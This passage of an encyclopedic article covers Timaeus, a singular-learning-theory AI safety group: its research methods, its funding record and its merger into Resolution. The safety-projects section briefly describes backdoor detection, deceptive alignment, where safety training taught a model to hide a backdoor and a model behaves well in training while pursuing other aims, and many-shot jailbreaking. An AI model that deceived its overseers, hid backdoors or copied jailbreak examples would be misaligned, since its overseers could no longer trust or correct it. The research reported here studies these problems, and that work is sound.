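In its second progress report, in February 2025, Timaeus announced that it had extended LLC estimation to models with billions of parameters. A few hundred samples from a handful of runs often gave consistent results, though Timaeus had feared that larger models would need far more. Borrowing techniques from RMSProp, a training algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight, also made the results less sensitive to the researcher's choices. Consistent estimates can still be wrong, and the check against exact values covered only linear networks.

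A month earlier, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) had proposed a rival measure. The paper accepts that the LLC is a useful measure of complexity, but objects that SGLD needs many passes through the data to settle and that the pull towards the trained weights is ad hoc. It instead estimates the volume of the region in which a network's outputs stay nearly the same. This needs only a few samples and works far from any minimum, which avoids the difficulty that Wang and colleagues had admitted. Timaeus's figure of a few hundred samples partly answers the objection about passes through the data, but not the one about the pull.

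Commenting on the 2024 proposal, Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research organization FAR.AI, worried more generally that SLT might explain little in practice, as he had seen with other elegant theories of deep learning. His example was the neural tangent kernel, an approximation that treats very wide networks as much simpler models. He therefore wanted stronger evidence than usual, and expected Timaeus to change direction if SLT proved a dead end. He also praised the team's execution and credited it with popularizing the study of networks through their training. Gleave disclosed that he was an informal adviser to Timaeus and said he had not evaluated the research in depth.

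### Susceptibilities and patterning

From 2025, the group moved from measuring how much structure a network has to asking which data produced it. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced susceptibilities, which measure how a part of a network would respond if the training data changed slightly. For an attention head and a particular token in context, the susceptibility is

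χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Here φ is the rise in the overall loss L when only the head's weights move away from their trained values, ℓ is the loss on that token, and Cov is the covariance over sampled weights. Estimating χ doesn't require retraining the model, because it uses the same kind of sampling as the LLC. After each head's average is subtracted, a negative value suggests that the head helps predict the token, and a positive value suggests that the head suppresses it.

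Each token in the 3-million-parameter model therefore has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. Baker and colleagues found that the main patterns of variation in these numbers separated the induction heads from the heads that memorize sequences. A single pattern accounted for more than 95% of the variation in each layer, so the differences that distinguish the circuits are comparatively small. In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues extended the method to Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters. They found clusters among 780,000 sets of susceptibilities, including clusters for the starts of sentences, mathematical notation and code. About half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders, a more common interpretability tool, had found in a larger Pythia model.

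A related method traces a model's behaviour back to individual training examples. Classical influence functions do this by inverting the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, but in a singular model that matrix has no inverse. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025), by Kreer, Wu and colleagues, replaces the inversion with sampling around the trained weights. The sampling method matched the best classical influence functions and scales to models with billions of parameters.

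Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, then ran the analysis in reverse. If a small change in the data, dh, produces a change in structure dμ = χ dh, a researcher who wants a particular change in structure can solve for the data:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

Here χ is a table of susceptibilities and χ⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a table that may not have one. The solution is the smallest change in the data that should have the desired effect.

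They first used this to control the induction circuit. They retrained the small language model with the relevant tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as heavily as usual, and trained four models at each setting. Giving the tokens no weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Counting them four times made the heads form sooner, and these models often had three induction heads rather than the usual one or two. The intervention did not affect induction alone, since giving the tokens no weight also changed how the model responded to word endings and numbers.

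In the second, harder experiment, Wang and Murfet trained transformers to recognize correctly nested brackets, but left out sequences with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could then get every training example right by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. Testing a model on the omitted sequences showed which method it had learned. Models trained on the original data classified an average of 31% of these sequences correctly, and most had learned to count.

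Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find examples that should make one algorithm more complex than the other. When they added examples meant to penalize nesting, the better algorithm, all 100 retrained models learned to count, with an average score of 0.4%. Examples meant to penalize counting made nesting more common but not universal, and raised the average score to 49.7%.

The successful push towards nesting also worked differently from how the theory predicted. The added examples should have raised the LLC of the counting solution, but the LLC fell for both solutions, and fell more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggested that the change in data was too large for a theory of infinitesimal changes. They also listed as limitations the small models and the large amount of compute needed to calculate susceptibilities, and said that the link from internal structure to safety needed further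 study. Even so, they used SLT to choose training data and mostly got the result they wanted from SGD, which is stronger evidence for the theory's relevance than a correlation between the LLC and behaviour.

### Plans and outcomes

In February 2024, Timaeus published plans to analyze GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by the end of the year and to find out by midyear whether automated circuit discovery was feasible. By the following February it had worked with much larger models than GPT-2, but it still expected new techniques for circuit discovery to arrive later in 2025. It had also promised a fuller outline of its new research directions within months, but the position paper that set out the broader agenda, *You Are What You Eat*, appeared about a year later.

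In its February 2025 report, Timaeus set closer deadlines. The paper on susceptibilities came out in April, as planned. Timaeus also hoped to demonstrate concrete safety improvements on frontier models within 6 to 12 months. At the end of that period, its most direct attempt to shape what a model learns was the patterning paper, which used a language model with 3 million parameters.

The four safety projects that Timaeus proposed on Manifund in 2024 changed more. In a final account posted there in August 2026, Hoogland explained that the group had not tried to finish all four because it had not received full funding and its priorities had shifted.

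Timaeus wanted to build an "understanding-based" evaluation, which would test how a model reaches its answers as well as whether they are right. It developed this with the UK AI Security Institute in a project called singular psychometrics, which aimed to use the LLC to distinguish a model that had memorized a benchmark from one that could generalize. In early 2025 Hoogland expected to finish by the end of March, but the group never published the project. Other researchers had independently taken up some of the main ideas, which made it less valuable. Some of what remained went into *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, a 2025 paper connecting SLT with data compression.

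Timaeus had also planned to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers, by measuring the LLC on different kinds of data. It never built a detector, but the idea seems to have been sound. According to Hoogland, someone else independently proposed a similar project and completed it successfully using the Bayesian influence function, a tool from Timaeus's own research.

A third proposal concerned deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. An earlier study had found that safety training could teach a model to hide a backdoor instead of removing it, and Timaeus wanted to know whether a bias towards simple changes explained this. The conceptual part of the proposal became *You Are What You Eat*. Hoogland wrote that the applied part continues in the work on patterning, which he said targets biases in reward models, the systems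 that score a model's answers during training. The experiments in the January 2026 version of *Patterning* did not involve reward models.

Timaeus dropped its study of many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour until the model copies them. It looked at related questions in a later paper, *Elicitation without Backpropagation*. The 2024 proposal also described a project with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, to measure how easily further training could undo the safety training of models with about 7 billion parameters. Hoogland's final account does not mention this project.

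## Funding and the merger into Resolution

Timaeus depended on grants. Between August 2023 and the merger in June 2026, it received about $2.65 million in grants whose amounts are public, not counting money conditional on matching donations. Almost 60% came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker later renamed Coefficient Giving. About a third came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants to a few wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The rest came through Manifund.

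Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records the Open Philanthropy grants, and Richardson (2025) gives the total for the first Manifund grants in *What makes a good "regrant"?*. SFF's amounts are recommendations, which the donor may not always follow.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose | Paid to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Four regrantors on Manifund | $143,200 | Six-month test of developmental interpretability | The founders |
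| Late 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20,000 | Support for the organizers of the 2023 summit | Center for Applied Rationality |
| Late 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $455,000 | General support | Ashgro |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $343,000 | General support | Ashgro |
| 2024 | Donors on Manifund | $80,680 | Four safety projects | Timaeus |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,557,000 | Operating expenses | Timaeus Research |
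| 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $70,000, plus up to $206,000 in matching funds | General support | Timaeus Research Inc. |
| Autumn 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $513,000, plus up to $316,000 in matching funds | General support | Timaeus Research, Inc. |

### The first grants

Manifund gives budgets to "regrantors", people it considers good judges of AI safety projects, who decide which projects receive grants, called "regrants". The founders had no other funding for the project when they applied on Manifund in the summer of 2023. They had also sent broader requests to SFF and Lightspeed Grants, another programme that relied largely on Tallinn's money.

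Evan Hubinger gave most of the Manifund money. Rachel Weinberg offered to add 10% to what other regrantors gave, and Hubinger accepted. Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch also contributed, and the total rose from $112,000 to $143,200.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) gives a slightly higher total of $599,700 raised by Timaeus in 2023. Subtracting SFF's $455,000 leaves $144,700, which is $1,500 more than the four regrantors gave. Small donors on Manifund's site may account for the difference, but Manifund did not explain it.

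Hubinger had mentored Hoogland at MATS, and by October he was also an advisor to Timaeus. Kidd was co-director of MATS. Richardson, who works at Manifund, thought this showed the system working as intended, because Hubinger knew things about Hoogland that other donors could not. It was also a conflict of interest, because Hubinger was judging someone he had mentored. His support is therefore weaker evidence of outside confidence in the project than a stranger's.

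Manifund accepts such conflicts of interest if the people involved disclose them. When Adam Gleave supported Timaeus's proposal in 2024, he disclosed that Hoogland used a co-working space run by Gleave's organization, which might earn a little more if Timaeus grew. Austin Chen of Manifund replied that regrantors did not generally have to be free of conflicts.

Hoogland told Richardson that the regrants let the team start months earlier. He was "pretty sure" they helped secure later funding, because other funders could see who was backing the work. Richardson thought the later money would probably have come anyway. The team had applied to SFF and Lightspeed before it received any regrants, which supports his view. The clearest benefit of the regrants was therefore the earlier start.

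Richardson also judged that the research had validated the agenda's central insight about phase transitions, a stronger claim than Timaeus had made. He called his own understanding of the subject shallow.

### Support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund

SFF asks several evaluators to estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant organization. An algorithm combines their estimates, and the donor can adjust the result. The process favours projects that excite at least one evaluator over projects that everyone mildly likes, which suits an unusual research programme such as Timaeus's.

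The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists two parts to that year's grant, $426,000 from its own round and $29,400 from Lightspeed. Lightspeed also recommended $50,900 for a separate project called "Carroll Developmental Interpretability", very probably for Liam Carroll.

In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $343,000 for Timaeus, all from its main panel of evaluators (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). In 2025, it recommended $276,000, including $195,000 from a panel set up to consider projects related to freedom, although evaluators that year often supported projects outside their panel's theme (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025).

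Only $70,000 of the 2025 money was unconditional. Tallinn promised the other $206,000 as matching funds, at 75 cents for each dollar that Timaeus raised elsewhere. To collect all of it, Timaeus had to raise about $275,000 by 30 September 2026, more than three months after the merger. It is unclear how much Timaeus collected.

### Becoming an independent organization

In 2024, Timaeus asked donors on Manifund for $670,000 to fund eight months of work on its four safety projects. The budget assigned $355,000 to researchers and research assistants, $145,000 to the core team and support staff, $55,000 to computing, and $30,000 to travel and retreats. The remaining $85,000 was for a financial reserve and the fees of a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers grants for a project.

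Donors gave $80,680, about 12% of the request. Timaeus said at the time that it had secured $800,000 since October 2023 from Manifund, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF). That was enough to last until the end of 2024. The first Manifund regrants and SFF's 2023 grant totaled about $598,000. If the $800,000 included both in full, the other two funds gave about $200,000 between them.

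Ashgro was Timaeus's fiscal sponsor and received its SFF grants in 2023 and 2024. Open Philanthropy's January 2025 grants went to Timaeus Research instead, and SFF named Timaeus Research Inc. as the recipient later that year. Timaeus had therefore set up its own corporation by about the time Murfet joined full-time.

Open Philanthropy's $1,557,000 was more than all the earlier grants in the table combined. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, describes the money as two grants for operating expenses and says Timaeus's research could lead to valuable applications in alignment.

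Manifund gives a higher figure for the same funder, listing separate 2025 grants of $2 million and $1.5 million. The $1.5 million may be the January total, rounded down, and the $2 million a later grant. If so, Timaeus received about $3.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2025, but the Good Ventures record confirms less than half of that.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems and funds safety research, also gave Timaeus grants. Hoogland did not state the amounts, but he wrote that AISI paid for the work on *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. AISI also collaborated with Timaeus, and some AISI researchers later joined Timaeus's leaders in a new organization.

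### The case for a larger organization

That organization launched as Sequent in June 2026. Its chief founder was Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, who had worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. Two of his colleagues from AISI's alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, joined him. The other four founders were Murfet, Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, all from Timaeus. They planned to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, with a large office in Berkeley and some staff working remotely.

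In its launch post, Resolution says it aims to find, before anyone trains a superintelligent AI, principled reasons to expect that it will be safe. Developers can check how a model behaves in training and in tests, but they also need to know whether it will behave well on long tasks in the outside world. Resolution argues that AI companies mostly fix problems as they appear and so learn little about when their methods will fail.

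A better theory of deep learning might provide such reasons. Another source is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training time and data. Such proofs exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution wants to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

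The founders hoped to combine SLT with scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI systems on tasks too difficult for people to check unaided. In one such method, debate, AI systems argue against each other before a judge. SLT might show when and how to intervene in a model's training, but not what behaviour to aim for, which scalable oversight might provide. A proof about debate is of little practical use if training never reaches the outcome the proof assumes, and learning theory could help show whether it will.

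This addresses a gap in Timaeus's research. Patterning can change which algorithm a small model learns, but someone has to know which one to aim for. There was little evidence that the combination would work. The founders cited their experience working together as a key example, but they never published their joint project, singular psychometrics.

The other main reason for the merger was automation. By 2026, coding agents could run experiments, and AI had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known mathematical problem. Resolution wants to use such systems for alignment research, using proofs and experiments as separate checks on their work. This approach requires a lot of computing power. It may also require strong security, because AI companies may not share their most advanced models with groups that lack it. A large organization can spread these costs over several lines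 of research.

Resolution says it knows of no single approach with a high chance of success, and it is not confident that automation will work in time, partly because errors of scientific judgement are hard to catch. It also says in its launch post that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier. That includes Timaeus, although Resolution credits Murfet's programme in the post with practical applications to models with billions of parameters.

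Resolution planned to give a handful of research directors, who would report to Irving, control over their own research, hiring and team culture to keep some of the advantages of small teams. The founders considered joining an AI company instead, but wanted to be free to raise the alarm if they found only obstacles. They also feared that a company would draw them into more urgent work.

They acknowledged that Resolution would compete with smaller groups in the field for experienced researchers, who are scarce. Resolution did not plan to recruit people who still needed substantial mentoring. Timaeus had taken on research assistants and mentored newcomers from its first months, so the merger may leave fewer openings for people at that stage.

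### The new name and the $160 million grant

Two weeks after the launch, the founders changed the name to Resolution because a former colleague had started a company called Sequent about a month before them. The organization says the new name refers both to a method of generating proofs in logic and to the resolution of singularities, the theorem on which Watanabe built SLT.

The founders initially hoped to raise $100–150 million. Coefficient Giving granted them $160 million, which Manifund describes as Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date. According to Resolution, $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organization needs. The base grant includes a small budget for Resolution to fund outside research and shared services. Coefficient Giving made the decision within six weeks of the first conversation.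 It is the only funder, though Resolution wants others to join later.

The full grant is about 60 times the $2.65 million that Timaeus had received in grants whose amounts are public. If Timaeus also received the larger 2025 grant that Manifund reports, the full grant is about 34 times the total.

In August 2026, Hoogland wrote that Timaeus "has now merged into Resolution". The launch post says that researchers from Timaeus were joining the founders, but not whether all the staff moved. Timaeus's legal status is less clear. SFF planned to announce its 2026 recommendations in the autumn, after the merger, but its list still names Timaeus Research, Inc. as the recipient and has no separate entry for Resolution. The application may date from before the merger, or the corporation may have continued to operate. Tallinn's share is $369,000 plus the matching funds, and $144,000 comes from Dustin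 Moskovitz, the co-founder of Good Ventures.

### Manifund's 53-fold return

After the $160 million grant, Manifund argued that its 2023 regrants might have been the best AI safety grants of that year. It treated a nonprofit's donors as if they held shares, like investors in a startup. A startup's value is the amount it raises divided by the fraction of the company it sells. If Timaeus had sold the same fraction every year, its value would have grown in proportion to the amount it raised.

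Manifund then credited Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's grant:

$160 million × 20% = $32 million

$32 million ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

$143,200 × 53 ≈ $7.6 million

The result is more than the $5.2 million budget of Manifund's entire regranting programme up to that point.

The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out dilution. When a startup issues new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller fraction of the company. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 donors would have kept only about half of their original stake. That stake would be worth $3.9 million, a return of about 27-fold.

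The 20% share is Manifund's guess. Manifund noted that about half of the founders came from Timaeus, but chose a lower figure because Irving might deserve much of the credit. Counting founders would put the share at 57%, since four of the seven came from Timaeus. The share would be smaller if based on research areas, since learning theory is one of five in Resolution's launch post and SLT is one of three topics within it.

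A better test is what Coefficient Giving would have done without Timaeus. If it would have given Irving's group a similar sum anyway, Timaeus deserves little credit for the grant. If Irving could not have started such an organization without Murfet and Hoogland, Timaeus may deserve more than 20% of the credit. Coefficient Giving had previously given Timaeus far less, which suggests that the merger and the plan for automation made a large difference, but this does not show how to divide the credit.

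The table shows what the 2023 regrants would be worth under different assumptions, still ignoring dilution.

| Credit to Timaeus | Counting the full $160 million | Counting only the $108 million base |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.9 million (13-fold) | $1.3 million (9-fold) |
| 10% | $3.8 million (27-fold) | $2.6 million (18-fold) |
| 20% | $7.6 million (53-fold) | $5.2 million (36-fold) |
| 50% | $19.1 million (133-fold) | $12.9 million (90-fold) |

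With the full grant, the regrants repay the whole $5.2 million budget only if Timaeus deserves at least 14% of the credit. With the base grant alone, even 20% of the credit is slightly too little to repay the budget before rounding.

A larger problem is that the calculation measures fundraising rather than results, so it will show a 53-fold return even if Resolution achieves nothing. *what happened to impact markets*, a post on the EA Forum, lists Resolution among the field's charitable nonprofits. Such organizations have no shares to sell, and Coefficient Giving has committed Resolution's grant before seeing what the new organization can do.

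Manifund (2026) repeated the figure in an appeal for at least $2 million for its next round of regrants. It presented Timaeus as one of several successes, which it selected after seeing how its early grants had turned out. Measuring the return on the whole programme would require including every regrant, even those whose recipients raised no more money.
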